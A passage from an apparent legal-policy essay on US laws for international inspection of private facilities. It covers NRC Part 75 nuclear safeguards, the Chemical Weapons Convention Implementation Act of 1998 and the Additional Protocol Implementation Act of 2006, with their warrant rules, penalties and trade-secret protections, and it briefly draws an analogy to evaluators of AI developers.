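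For older plants, it is harder to argue that the owner agreed to inspection in exchange for a licence. The Arkansas reactor at the top of the list began commercial operation in December 1974, more than five years before Part 75 existed. When the NRC added the duty, the company had already built the reactor and could hardly abandon it. A court would probably still uphold the duty, given how heavily the government already supervised reactors, but the owner's consent is partly a legal fiction. A government that wants real consent to foreign inspection would do better to announce the condition before companies invest.

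Another weakness is that the duty sits in regulations, which the NRC can change without a vote in Congress. The NRC can also exempt a company if the law and the safeguards agreements permit. In 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a broad reform of the agency's rules. According to the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, two of the resulting proposals affect Part 75. One is on licensing very small reactors, and the other is on reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight. HPS (2026) gives planned release dates of March and June 2026. Whatever the NRC changes, the United States would still owe the IAEA the access it promised.

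### How often the IAEA has used its access

Hirsch wrote in 2004 that the IAEA had carried out only 18 inspections in the United States since 1980, although more than 250 plants were eligible. Government figures are far higher. Hanks's 2021 slides, *Implementation of IAEA Safeguards within the United States*, list about 200 inspections between 1980 and 1993 and about 600 more between 1993 and 2009. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a conference abstract from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the NRC, gives more than 700 at about 20 plants since 1981. Hirsch was probably counting plants rather than visits, since his figure is close to the number of plants inspected. The IAEA has inspected fewer than one in ten of the roughly 300 plants on the eligible list.

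In the first period, inspectors visited six nuclear power plants, six fuel factories, a spent fuel store and a centrifuge enrichment plant, for varying lengths of time. In the second, the Clinton administration was removing surplus uranium and plutonium from military stocks and wanted to show other countries that the material would not return to weapons. It asked the IAEA to monitor part of the material and paid for the work. Most of the sites belonged to the government, including storage vaults at Hanford in Washington state and Rocky Flats in Colorado, but inspectors also went to a private plant in Lynchburg, Virginia. Three quarters of the inspections therefore came from a programme to which the government had invited the inspectors, and they are weak evidence of whether Part 75 would work against an unwilling company.

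The IAEA has inspected few private nuclear plants in the United States. Hanks listed 13 NRC-licensed plants that it inspected at various times between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel factories and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium. In 2020 the NRC counted 12, and said the IAEA had selected none for inspection since 2010. By 2021 the only American site under routine inspection was the K-Area vault at Savannah River in South Carolina, which belongs to the Department of Energy and has no NRC licence.

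Four private plants have lighter duties under a protocol unique to the US agreement. They send the IAEA design information and regular accounts but have no routine inspections, although inspectors may visit to check the design information. Three of them make reactor fuel: Framatome in Richland, Washington; Westinghouse in Columbia, South Carolina; and Global Nuclear Fuel in Wilmington, North Carolina. The fourth is Urenco's centrifuge enrichment plant in Eunice, New Mexico. The arrangement costs the IAEA little and still helps it follow nuclear material that these plants send abroad.

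The Additional Protocol has produced even less activity. Hanks recorded only two complementary access visits in the United States, both in 2010, to a fuel factory in Lynchburg, Virginia, and a metals company in Boyertown, Pennsylvania.

The rules remain in force, and the NRC began renewing the paperwork approval for Part 75 in December 2025. PolicyRisk's summary of the NRC's notice, *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended*, puts the burden at 3,234 hours a year for ten respondents. About six are small holders of nuclear material in Puerto Rico and other Caribbean territories, which a separate safeguards agreement covers. That would leave about four others, which matches the number of private plants that send in accounts.

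The United States has a well-developed legal duty to admit inspectors, but few companies have had to carry it out. The industry may have accepted the duty more easily because a plant on the list is unlikely to be selected. With so few cases, nobody knows how the NRC would respond if a company with an important secret refused to open a building, or whether it would shut down a power station to satisfy the IAEA.

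### Companies without a nuclear licence

Part 75 requires a licensee that makes centrifuge components, zirconium tubes or reactor control rods to report that work each year and allow complementary access. But it does not apply to the rotor-tube factory in the opening example, which needs no licence from the NRC.

This gap mattered little under the voluntary offer, because nearly everyone who holds large amounts of nuclear material needs a licence. The NRC notes that the Additional Protocol applies to more American plants and companies. In 2006 Congress had to provide a separate way to inspect those outside the licensing system, based on consent and warrants.

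## Chemical plants: the US statute of 1998

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, foreign inspectors visit private American factories that have never needed anything like a reactor licence. The treaty's members promise not to make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they let OPCW inspectors visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites. Inspections include civilian plants because many weapon ingredients have everyday uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in fountain and felt-tip pens, but chemists can also turn it into mustard gas.

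The Senate consented to the treaty on 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, and it took effect five days later. American courts could not apply it directly to a factory owner, so the United States needed a statute. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* became law only on 21 October 1998, so for almost 18 months the country had to give the OPCW access to private plants but had no law written to make owners grant it. The act relies mainly on the owner's consent, backed by a warrant, whereas the nuclear rules rely on a licence condition.

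### Routine visits and challenge inspections

The Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules, or lists. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that armies have used as weapons or could easily use, and that have little peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry makes in large commercial quantities. Plants that make many other organic chemicals form a further group. *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (Yoo, 1998) cites an estimate by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment that the United States had more than 10,000 sites in this last group and perhaps a few dozen Schedule 1 sites.

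Companies report their work with these chemicals to the government, which declares the plants to the OPCW. The OPCW then makes routine inspections to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is diverting chemicals to weapons. Inspectors can interview staff, read records, take photographs and collect samples.

A member state that accuses another of breaking the treaty can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in the accused state's territory, including an undeclared factory or a private home. The accusing state must describe its concern and the information behind it, and may send an observer. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop the inspection within 12 hours if a three-quarters majority finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. According to Hersey and Ventura, the host country must let the inspectors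 into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. American officials can use those 108 hours to find a judge if the owner refuses entry.

### The government's case in 1996

On 10 September 1996, Richard Shiffrin, a deputy assistant attorney general, told a Senate subcommittee that the inspections would be lawful. The Justice Department planned to rely on consent, backed by warrants. Shiffrin added that four major environmental laws already covered most of the plants the government would declare, so their owners were used to supervision. The owners would also know in advance that inspectors might come.

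Shiffrin also considered what would happen if a judge refused a warrant for a challenge inspection. The treaty requires the host country to allow "the greatest degree of access taking into account any constitutional obligations" on searches and property. He concluded that if the Fourth Amendment blocked a search, the United States would still be complying fully with the treaty.

The chemical industry supported ratification. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had backed a global ban since the 1980s, although it warned in 1989 that losing trade secrets could severely damage a giant company and destroy a small one. American chemical companies also risked losing access to markets in member countries if the United States stayed out of the treaty. But small companies often could not spread the cost of an inspection over their business or pass it on through government contracts, as large ones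 could.

Days after the testimony, the Clinton administration found that it lacked the votes in the Senate despite industry support, and it withdrew the treaty until the following year.

### Searches without a judge

Much of the legal dispute concerned draft bills that protected owners less than Shiffrin's testimony suggested. A government arms control lawyer, writing as "John Adams" in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), complained that the Senate bill of May 1996 let officials seek a warrant but did not require one. The House bill of 1997 provided for warrants for challenge inspections but not routine ones. The first Senate bill of 1997 told judges to issue a warrant promptly on a short sworn written statement that did not have to contain evidence of a violation. It also barred courts from issuing injunctions against inspections.

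Supporters hoped to rely on the exception for closely regulated industries. Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "pernicious to the core" in his Senate testimony. He thought that the Fourth Amendment required an independent person to examine the facts of each case, and that the exception let an agency write its own rules and then treat them as a substitute for evidence. He also doubted that the treaty limited inspectors enough to meet the Supreme Court's own test.

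Rotunda, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1998), argued that chemical companies did not belong to a closely regulated industry. He relied on *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency photograph a chemical plant from the air but said the company had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings. Rotunda also pointed out that the treaty reached well beyond big chemical companies, to soap makers and even garages.

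These are good arguments against inspections without a warrant, but they do little to weaken the scheme that Shiffrin defended. Under *Barlow's*, the government can get an administrative warrant even in an ordinary industry if it chooses sites by a neutral plan. The critics had a stronger case about undeclared places, because an accusation from another government is not a neutral plan.

Rotunda also argued that the treaty's loopholes made its searches unreasonable. He cited *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law requiring candidates for certain state offices to pass a drug test. Candidates could choose the test date within a 30-day period, so most drug users could stop for a while and pass, and the Court counted this against the law. Rotunda saw the same weakness in the treaty, which let inspectors examine lorries leaving a site but not employees'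 cars, even though a car boot could hold enough nerve agent to kill many people. But Georgia required the test without suspicion or a warrant, and a search approved by a judge does not need the same justification.

The proposed ban on injunctions drew the sharpest criticism. Barry Kellman and Edward Tanzman, two supporters of the treaty, had suggested in 1994 that an owner should be able to claim damages after an unconstitutional search but not to stop it beforehand. They feared an injunction would put the United States in breach of the treaty. Rotunda answered that the government may take property if it pays, but payment does not make an illegal search legal. Pilon asked whether the same reasoning would let the government restrict speech and compensate the speaker. Hersey and Ventura thought the ban in the 1997 Senate bill was unconstitutional, because only an injunction could prevent the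 violation.

### Whether the treaty's constitutional clause was enough

The critics also doubted the clause that Shiffrin relied on. Rotunda noted that only the government could invoke it, so a factory owner had no claim under it. Because the clause covered access during challenge inspections, he feared that other countries would infer that constitutional limits did not apply elsewhere in the treaty. The government also could not use the clause to hide a violation, and without going inside, inspectors could hardly tell whether a refusal was hiding one.

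Hersey and Ventura made a more practical objection. If the United States refused a challenge inspection to protect a factory owner's rights, other countries would assume that it was covering something up, as Americans would if Iran refused an American request on the same grounds. The treaty requires a country that limits access to make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in another way, but a government that cannot let inspectors into the building may have little to offer except its own assurances.

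Shiffrin and his critics were partly answering different questions. The clause probably excuses the United States from a charge of breaking the treaty when a judge refuses a warrant in good faith, but it cannot reassure the country that made the accusation. Pilon thought this dilemma had no solution, because if the United States insisted on its constitutional limits, other countries could insist on theirs, and the inspections would stop serving their purpose.

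### Inspectors whom no American official appointed

Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, raised a different problem, which concerns the Constitution's Appointments Clause. Under the clause, the president generally nominates federal officers and the Senate confirms them. The Supreme Court has held that anyone who exercises substantial authority under federal law must go through this procedure. It stops one branch from controlling appointments and lets voters hold somebody responsible for what officials do.

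OPCW inspectors do not go through the appointment process that the Constitution sets for federal officers. Yoo argued that under the treaty they would choose American sites and search them with the force of federal law, while answering only to an organisation in The Hague. Adams agreed, arguing that deciding what to search and then searching it are traditional duties of federal law enforcement officers. Pilon added that Congress has only the powers the people gave it, and that these do not include authorising foreign officials to search Americans.

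Pilon reported that Yoo, one of the objectors, had suggested in Senate testimony that a federal judicial officer should have to issue a warrant before any search, so that an American official would decide whether to enter. Adams thought this might answer both the Appointments Clause and the Fourth Amendment objections, as long as the judge was free to refuse and did not merely approve whatever the OPCW asked for. Pilon agreed that the change would help constitutionally, but thought it would alter the treaty's inspection system so much that other members might want to renegotiate or claim the same limits.

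One can also question whether inspectors exercise the kind of authority Yoo had in mind. They gather information and report it to the OPCW. They cannot fine an owner, arrest anyone or close a plant, and if an owner resists, only American officials can use force or prosecute. IAEA inspectors, whom the Senate does not confirm either, had been visiting private American nuclear plants under federal rules since the early 1980s. Long practice does not prove that something is constitutional, but Yoo's argument would have cast doubt on those visits too. This reply to Yoo is weaker where an owner must admit a foreign inspector or face a penalty and no American official has reviewed the visit, as would have been the case for routine inspections under the House bill.

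### Consent first, then a warrant

Under the 1998 statute's inspection rules, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the government must ask the owner or manager for consent before each inspection. The person asked may refuse "for any reason or no reason", and the government then needs a judge's approval to inspect.

If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. It has to give the judge whatever the OPCW has supplied about how it chose the plant, along with an affidavit. The affidavit must show that:

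- the Convention is in force for the United States, and the plant must report data and is subject to routine inspection;
- the visit has one of the purposes that the Act lists, such as checking that a plant's activities match its declaration;
- the OPCW chose the plant by the treaty's procedures, which for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants means a random choice weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about the declared sites;
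- the plant has not already had more than one routine inspection that year, unless it works with Schedule 1 chemicals;
- the visit will not take the number of routine inspections in the country above 20 that year, if it is to a Schedule 3 or other organic chemical plant.

The affidavit must also describe the areas and documents that inspectors want to see, and give the earliest start and latest finish times for the inspection. If the affidavit shows all this, the judge must promptly issue the warrant, which repeats these limits.

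This list turns the Supreme Court's idea of a neutral plan into a form that an official can fill in. It also limits the burden on industry. If the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate of more than 10,000 plants was right, a maximum of 20 visits a year gives each plant, on average, less than a one in 500 chance of a visit.

If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, the Act requires the government to get a criminal warrant, even for a declared plant. In 1996 the Justice Department had expected to use administrative warrants for declared plants, which would have given owners less protection. The government must give the judge the accusing country's evidence or reasons, where appropriate, and any other evidence of a violation. The Act therefore does not remove the difficulty, noted earlier, of getting a warrant when the accusing country won't share its evidence.

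The Act makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse or obstruct an inspection that it authorises. But it also gives owners the right to withhold consent without any reason, so the offence can sensibly begin only once the government has a warrant from a judge.

The hearing is ex parte unless the government asks otherwise. But the warrant provisions leave out the earlier bill's ban on injunctions. The Act also addresses Rotunda's fear that the government would make companies give up their rights in exchange for contracts. It bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose connected with the Convention, as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. Congress thus ruled out for chemical plants the kind of bargain that supports nuclear plant inspections and that Stockton had recommended for contractors and licensees in national security work.

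For some plants, the US government and the OPCW also negotiate a facility agreement that sets the procedures for visits in advance. The owner may help prepare it and watch the negotiations, as far as the treaty allows. Shiffrin expected these agreements to encourage consent, because an owner who knows which rooms the inspectors will enter has less reason to refuse.

### Escorts, samples and objections to inspectors

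The government must give the owner written notice within six hours of the OPCW announcing a routine inspection, or as soon as possible after that. The notice explains why the OPCW chose the plant and names the inspectors. For a challenge inspection, the notice must also include the accusing country's reasons, where appropriate.

Federal employees accompany the inspectors, and under the U.S. Code one of them must be a special agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), except at plants where the government is destroying its own chemical weapons. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may not come. Their exclusion makes it easier for an owner to consent, since the visit cannot double as a pollution or workplace safety inspection. The FBI requirement suggests that Congress was thinking about espionage as well as chemical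 weapons. In 1999, under the heading "Protection of United States Companies", Congress set aside up to $2 million over two years to cover the FBI's costs.

Inspectors may look at anything on the premises that is relevant to whether the plant complies with the treaty, within the limits of any warrant or facility agreement. Unless the Convention requires it, they may not look at financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data, or at most sales data. The Act also keeps the exemption Rotunda had criticised, which covers employees' cars leaving the site. If inspectors want a sample, the owner decides who takes it, and nobody may send it to a laboratory outside the United States for analysis.

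The president can object to individual inspectors. The Act requires him to give great weight to a reasonable belief that a person has taken part in terrorism, has done something that would be a serious crime under American law, or would endanger the country's security or economy. No court can review his decision. Under the treaty, a country can reject names when the OPCW proposes its list of inspectors, but once it has notice of a particular visit, it cannot have someone removed from the team. If a country's objections leave the OPCW short of inspectors, the director-general must refer the matter to the Executive Council.

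### Who pays if an inspector leaks a secret

Under the treaty, the OPCW must protect confidential information, but there is no scheme for compensating a company that loses it. Rotunda wanted Congress to create one, though he expected such claims to be hard to prove. A company might suspect that an inspector had copied its process, but the inspector would be abroad and could ignore an American subpoena. He proposed that the US government bear the consequences, because it had let the inspector in.

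Congress largely accepted this. A company can sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims if OPCW staff take its property without just compensation, as if an American official had done it. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liability of United States* section, the company must present enough evidence to suggest that the actions of an inspector or OPCW official caused its confidential business information to leak or be taken without permission. The government must then disprove the claim. This helps the company considerably, because the government has to find out what a foreign inspector did after going home.

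The company still has to discover the leak and connect it to the visit, and a competitor that has learned a process from an inspector is unlikely to say so. Criminal penalties for disclosing confidential information also apply to the OPCW's inspection staff, but Adams noted that inspectors' diplomatic immunity would make prosecution difficult unless the OPCW waived it. For most companies, the claim against their own government is therefore the more useful protection.

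### The Act in use and the American exemptions

Putting the statute into effect took further steps. On 25 June 1999, President Clinton gave the Commerce Department authority to obtain and carry out certain warrants. The department's detailed rules for routine inspections of declared plants are in Part 716 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Act requires the president to send Congress a yearly report, with an unclassified version, that gives the number of inspections in the United States and the names of the companies that reported data.

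The Act reached the Supreme Court in *Bond v. United States*, a case that did not involve inspectors. According to Rosenkranz, a Georgetown law professor who filed a brief in the case, Bond put chemicals on another woman's doorknob, car door and mailbox, and a federal prosecutor charged her under the Act. In 2014 the Court held that the Act did not cover such a local crime. It did not need to consider the warrant rules or the Appointments Clause.

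Two provisions that protect American companies fit badly with the treaty. One lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he decides that it may threaten national security. The treaty lets a country protect its security during a challenge inspection through managed access, but not by refusing the inspection. The other provision bans sending samples abroad, so the OPCW cannot have an American sample analysed at a foreign laboratory, even if the accusing state distrusts an American laboratory's result.

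Rotunda had pointed out that the treaty forbids reservations to its main articles, and that a law contrary to the treaty would put the United States in breach of international law. Other members can fairly complain about both exemptions, and can also copy them. A government with something to hide could pass a law with the same security exception and point to the American one when challenged. The United States would then have to argue that its president, unlike other leaders, could be trusted with this power.

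## The US Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006

The United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 18 December 2006, extends to companies without a nuclear licence, such as the rotor-tube factory in the opening example. It follows the main steps of the 1998 chemical weapons statute, under which the government seeks consent first and then a warrant. Most of its differences from that statute favour the government.

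### Where the Protocol lets inspectors go

Article 5 of the Protocol divides the places that inspectors may visit into three classes. The first covers places that hold nuclear material, once held it, or share a site with a plant that holds it. The second covers places that do related work without nuclear material, such as a factory making centrifuge parts or a laboratory studying enrichment. The third covers anywhere else the IAEA names, but inspectors may go there only to take environmental samples such as soil, water or swabs. The table summarizes the terms Hirsch sets out for each class.

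| Place | Reason the IAEA needs | Minimum notice | If the state cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on the site of a declared nuclear plant | To check for undeclared nuclear material or activities | 24 hours, or two hours or less alongside another inspection there | No exception |
| Other declared places with nuclear material, such as uranium mines | To check for undeclared nuclear material or activities | 24 hours | No exception |
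| Closed plants that once used nuclear material | To confirm that they have closed | 24 hours | No exception |
| Declared factories and laboratories without nuclear material | To resolve a question about the state's declaration | 24 hours | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Any other place, for environmental samples | To resolve a question about the state's declaration | 24 hours | The state must try nearby places or other means |

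The two-hour rule grew out of the experience at Tuwaitha in Iraq. It lets inspectors who are already at a nuclear site ask to see a neighboring building before anyone has time to empty it.

Article 4 of the Additional Protocol bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Before the IAEA asks to enter a parts factory, it must give the state a chance to resolve the question that prompted the request, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the United States told the IAEA that it foresaw no circumstances in which inspectors would need to skip this step there.

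Article 6 limits what inspectors may do once inside. At a uranium mine or a waste store, they can count items, measure and sample nuclear material, and read records about its quantity and origin. At an undeclared place, they can take environmental samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors there only if the samples do not resolve the question. Hirsch thought even the broadest of these powers could not fairly be called invasive.

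The last column of the table matters most for a country with strong constitutional limits on searches. A state that is "unable to provide such access" to a parts factory does not break the Protocol if it makes every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the IAEA in some other way. Hirsch read "unable" as covering only cases where access would conflict with a state's fundamental law. Under a looser reading, Iran could block a visit by pointing to an ordinary statute. He expected that the United States might need the exception.

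The United States could therefore still comply with the Protocol if an American judge refused to let inspectors into the rotor-tube factory, but not if a judge kept them out of a uranium mine, because the Protocol has no exception for places with nuclear material. Hirsch answered that governments usually regulate such places closely, so domestic law is least likely to block inspectors there. That is plausible for mines, which the Supreme Court has recognised as a closely regulated industry. But the Act gives a mine owner the same right to refuse as anyone else, so officials still need a judge to sign an order.

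### From the IAEA's request to the factory gate

The IAEA sends its request to the US government, and the U.S. Code bars any visit the government has not authorised. An executive order of February 2008 lets the Commerce Department obtain and carry out warrants for the places it regulates. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs American export controls, does this work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008) cover companies that the NRC and the states do not already regulate. These companies include makers of centrifuge rotor tubes, nuclear-grade graphite and reactor control rods, as well as some research laboratories and uranium mines. Each must report on the previous year by 31 January. A parts maker gives its name and location, a brief description of the work and an estimate of annual production. The government uses these reports to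 prepare the declaration it sends to the IAEA each May.

Each time the IAEA asks for a visit, the government must give the owner a separate written notice as soon as possible. If it cannot reach the owner, it may post the notice at the site. The notice gives the purpose of the visit, the reason for choosing the place, the planned activities, the expected start and length, and the inspectors' names and titles. The inspectors and the American officials must show their credentials before entering.

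The American escort is smaller than at a chemical plant. The Act limits it to the minimum number of officials necessary and does not require an FBI agent. The Act excludes the same regulators as the chemical statute, and also the Mine Safety and Health Administration.

The owner, or the person in charge of the place, may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Complementary Access* gives the owner four hours to answer. Silence counts as refusal, and the bureau then seeks an administrative warrant. Consent covers any area, object or record that the inspectors need for the purpose of the visit, except matters of national security and technology under arms export controls.

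As under the chemical statute, a federal judge normally hears the application without the owner. The government must give the judge all appropriate information about why the IAEA chose the place, together with an affidavit. Under the U.S. Code, the affidavit must:

- state that the Protocol is in force;
- state that the place is open to complementary access under the Protocol;
- state that the purpose of the visit is consistent with Article 4;
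- state that the request is in accordance with Article 4;
- assure the judge that inspectors will do and collect only what Article 6 allows;
- list the items, documents and areas that the search will cover;
- give the earliest start, the expected length and the times of day;
- state the ground for selecting the place.

The government can justify the selection of a place on either of two grounds. It can show specific evidence that gives probable cause to believe that a required report is incorrect or incomplete and that the place contains evidence of this, or it can show that the place was chosen neutrally under a reasonable general plan. The Supreme Court accepted the same two grounds for workplace inspections.

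Officials can draft much of the affidavit in advance, because several items hardly change from one visit to the next. Justifying the choice of site is harder, at least for a factory without nuclear material. A neutral selection plan suits uranium mines, which the IAEA may visit selectively to check for undeclared activity. It suits a parts factory badly, because the Protocol allows a visit there only to resolve a particular question, and a question about one company's output singles that company out. The government will usually need specific evidence instead. An inconsistency in the company's figures might be enough, but a vague doubt at the IAEA would not.

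The 2006 Act's warrant requirement is easier for the government to meet than the chemical statute's. An administrative warrant is enough under the Act even when the IAEA suspects something, whereas the chemical statute requires a criminal warrant whenever another country has made an accusation.

Under the Act, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant once the affidavit is complete. Hirsch, discussing the same words in an earlier bill, wrote that a judge need not obey them and that they express a hope of meeting the 24-hour deadline. That reading also helps defend the Act. If judges had to approve every warrant the government requested, the critics who wanted an independent decision in the chemical weapons debate would have a strong case against it.

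The warrant repeats the contents of the affidavit and adds the names of the IAEA team members and the officials accompanying them. A late change of inspector could therefore require going back to the judge.

### Entry at two hours' notice

The Act lets the government enter without consent or a warrant only where the Protocol requires access within two hours or less, and only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment".

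This provision gives officials no power that the Constitution would otherwise deny them. They would have to argue that a nuclear site is closely regulated or that some other exception applies. The provision can apply only to buildings on the site of a declared nuclear plant, because the two-hour rule applies nowhere else, so it does not cover the rotor-tube factory.

The Bush administration's first bill reached Congress in November 2003. According to Hirsch, it would have let officials enter any place without consent or a warrant whenever the Fourth Amendment permitted. The Act of 2006 allows this only for short-notice visits and requires officials to ask for consent before all others. Congress therefore gave most owners more protection than the Constitution requires.

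### When a refusal becomes an offence

The Act seems to contradict itself. One provision lets an owner refuse complementary access for no reason, and the next makes it unlawful to "willfully" refuse or obstruct it. On a quick reading, an owner who turns an official away is both using a legal right and committing a crime.

The second provision covers only access "authorized by this subchapter". The subchapter authorises a visit once the owner has consented, a judge has issued a warrant, or the rule on short-notice entry applies. An owner who refuses before any of these has happened commits no offence, because there is no authorised visit to obstruct. An owner who still refuses after officials return with a warrant does commit one.

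The Act says that complementary access to any place covered by the Protocol "is authorized in accordance with this chapter", but courts would probably not read this as authorising every visit from the start. That reading would make the right to refuse worthless, and courts avoid interpretations that make one part of a statute cancel another. It would also let the government punish an owner for insisting on a warrant, which the Supreme Court ruled out in the San Francisco housing case.

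The Commerce Department's rules support the first reading. Under these rules, the bureau is to seek a warrant when an owner refuses. The government and the IAEA may negotiate arrangements in advance for a particular site, but under the Code of Federal Regulations these do not limit the owner's right to withhold consent when a request arrives. Preserving that right would make little sense if using it were a crime.

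Someone who consents to a visit and then locks a laboratory door has probably obstructed it, because consent covers any area the inspectors need. An operator who refuses a short-notice entry may commit the offence by refusing, even though no judge has reviewed the request. Whether the refusal was lawful would depend on whether the entry satisfied the Fourth Amendment, which the operator would learn only afterwards. The Los Angeles hotel owners won their case over a similar problem, though a court might treat a nuclear site differently.

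### What refusal can cost

An unlawful refusal carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each day it continues counts as a separate violation, so a 30-day refusal could cost $750,000. The same maximum applies to failing to keep records or submit reports, but those penalties do not multiply by the day.

Under the U.S. Code, a company facing a penalty has 15 days after receiving notice to ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, who must weigh factors such as its ability to pay, its record and how much it was to blame. The head of the agency can change the decision within 60 days, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court.

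The criminal penalty under the Act is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The comparable offence under the chemical weapons statute carries a maximum of one year in prison. Both laws let owners refuse at the first request.

The government can also ask a federal district court to stop a violation or compel the company to act. This may be the most effective remedy against a large manufacturer, which might pay $25,000 a day to protect a valuable process but would find it much harder to defy a court.

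### A rotor-tube maker refuses

Suppose the factory reports that it made 2,000 rotor tubes in a year, and a foreign government tells the IAEA that its enrichment plant received 2,600 from the company. The IAEA asks the United States to explain the difference. The bureau writes to the company, which has 15 days to supply the information. The company blames a clerical error abroad, but the IAEA is not convinced.

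If the IAEA asks at 9 a.m. on Monday for access at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the bureau notifies the company at 10 a.m., and the manager refuses by 2 p.m., the government has 19 hours to get a warrant. Hirsch thought it might be difficult to get one within the Protocol's notice period, but he pointed out that officials could start preparing the papers while the IAEA's question was still under discussion.

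The missing 600 tubes are the specific evidence. The affidavit would say that they suggest an incorrect report, and that the factory's production and shipping records would show whether the report was correct. A judge could reasonably accept this. If the IAEA treated the foreign government's figures as confidential and told the Americans only that it had found an inconsistency, the judge would have much less evidence to consider.

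If the judge signs the warrant, the bureau's team arrives with it and the inspectors on Tuesday, and the owner can no longer legally refuse them. If the judge does not sign, the United States tells the IAEA that it cannot provide access and offers an alternative. It might hand over copies of the shipping records or ask a neighbouring business to admit the inspectors, which the rules expressly allow. The IAEA then has to decide whether that answers its question about 600 rotor tubes.

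Most managers would probably consent to an inspection rather than make the government get a warrant. The warrant takes a few hours to obtain, the owner does not take part in the hearing, and a refusal invites suspicion. Managers would do better to spend those hours preparing the building.

### What the company can keep from the inspectors

Unless the Protocol requires it, inspectors may not look at data on finance, sales, marketing, prices, staff, patents, environmental or workplace safety compliance, or research. They may look at production and shipment data, which are the figures they come to check.

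The exclusion of research data has limits. The Protocol requires states to declare certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle, including some private work on enrichment and reprocessing, so the Commerce rules make an exception for research data that a company has reported on the forms for that purpose. For other research data and the rest of the excluded records, the leader of the American host team decides whether access is both appropriate and necessary, after hearing the company and consulting colleagues. A law on AI developers that copied the exclusion without such an exception would shut evaluators out of much of what they came to examine, because a developer's own safety tests are research data.

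Before the visit starts, the company may give a briefing of up to an hour. During the visit, the host team applies managed access. If this stops the inspectors from finishing their work, the team must make every reasonable effort to help them some other way. No document, photograph or sample leaves the site unless the host team agrees.

The only respondent to comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rules in 2008 complained that they gave no clear standard for deciding what counted as confidential business information. The bureau replied that the owner makes the initial decision, and that an advance team can help if time permits. The help is free, but under 24 hours' notice the team may not arrive. The rules don't require companies to prepare a plan for managed access in advance, but a careful owner would, because there will be little time once a request comes.

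Some factories make military goods as well, and inspectors may see technology under arms export controls only with government authorisation. The owner must also identify any such technology to the host team as soon as practicable after receiving the notice.

A company's information has less protection once it leaves the site. The Act exempts information that the government collects under it from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. But unlike the chemical statute, it has no provision letting a company sue the United States if an international inspector leaks its secrets. A rotor-tube maker would have to rely on general law, such as the constitutional right to compensation for taken property.

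The Senate addressed leaks only in its resolution approving the treaty (the Federation of American Scientists reproduces the resolution). If the president finds that an IAEA employee has wilfully disclosed an American company's confidential information and caused a financial loss, he must notify Congress within 30 days, which might embarrass the IAEA but does not compensate the company.

### The national security exclusion

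The American Protocol copies the model text that other countries sign, with two additions for national security. Article 1 lets the United States exclude activities of "direct national security significance" and the places and information associated with them. The United States may also admit inspectors to such places on its own terms, using managed access. It alone decides when either provision applies.

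On 30 April 2002, Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the IAEA, wrote to its director general to explain how the United States would use these rights. He called the exclusion a "unilateral prerogative" that nobody could challenge, and said the United States would make "full and repeated use" of it. The United States would declare an activity only if it could give the IAEA enough access to check the declaration. It would not allow environmental sampling at current or former weapons production sites. The Senate made its consent subject to the principles in the letter, and Congress wrote them into the Act's findings.

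Even with these assurances, a company could not rely on the exclusion simply because it did not want inspectors to visit. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, told senators that it was "not a national inconvenience exception".

The Act adds its own restrictions. The United States may not declare to the IAEA, or open to its inspectors, any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. It also may not give the IAEA classified information. Nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism may not enter to carry out inspections. American officials must accompany inspectors at all times, and the president must order security assessments of the places open to inspection at least every five years. These assessments cover risks to national security information, so they do little to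 protect ordinary trade secrets.

The rules on environmental sampling may have the greatest effect. Before inspectors can take a sample, the president must determine that sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose anything of direct national security significance. The president must also report to Congress. Setting a good example for other countries does not count as a reason for sampling.

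The IAEA may visit undeclared places only to take environmental samples. In the United States, a visit to an undeclared factory or private house would also require a presidential determination before the question of a warrant arose. This requirement makes such visits very unlikely, so Congress avoided most of the constitutional problems that visits on suspicion had raised under the chemical treaty.

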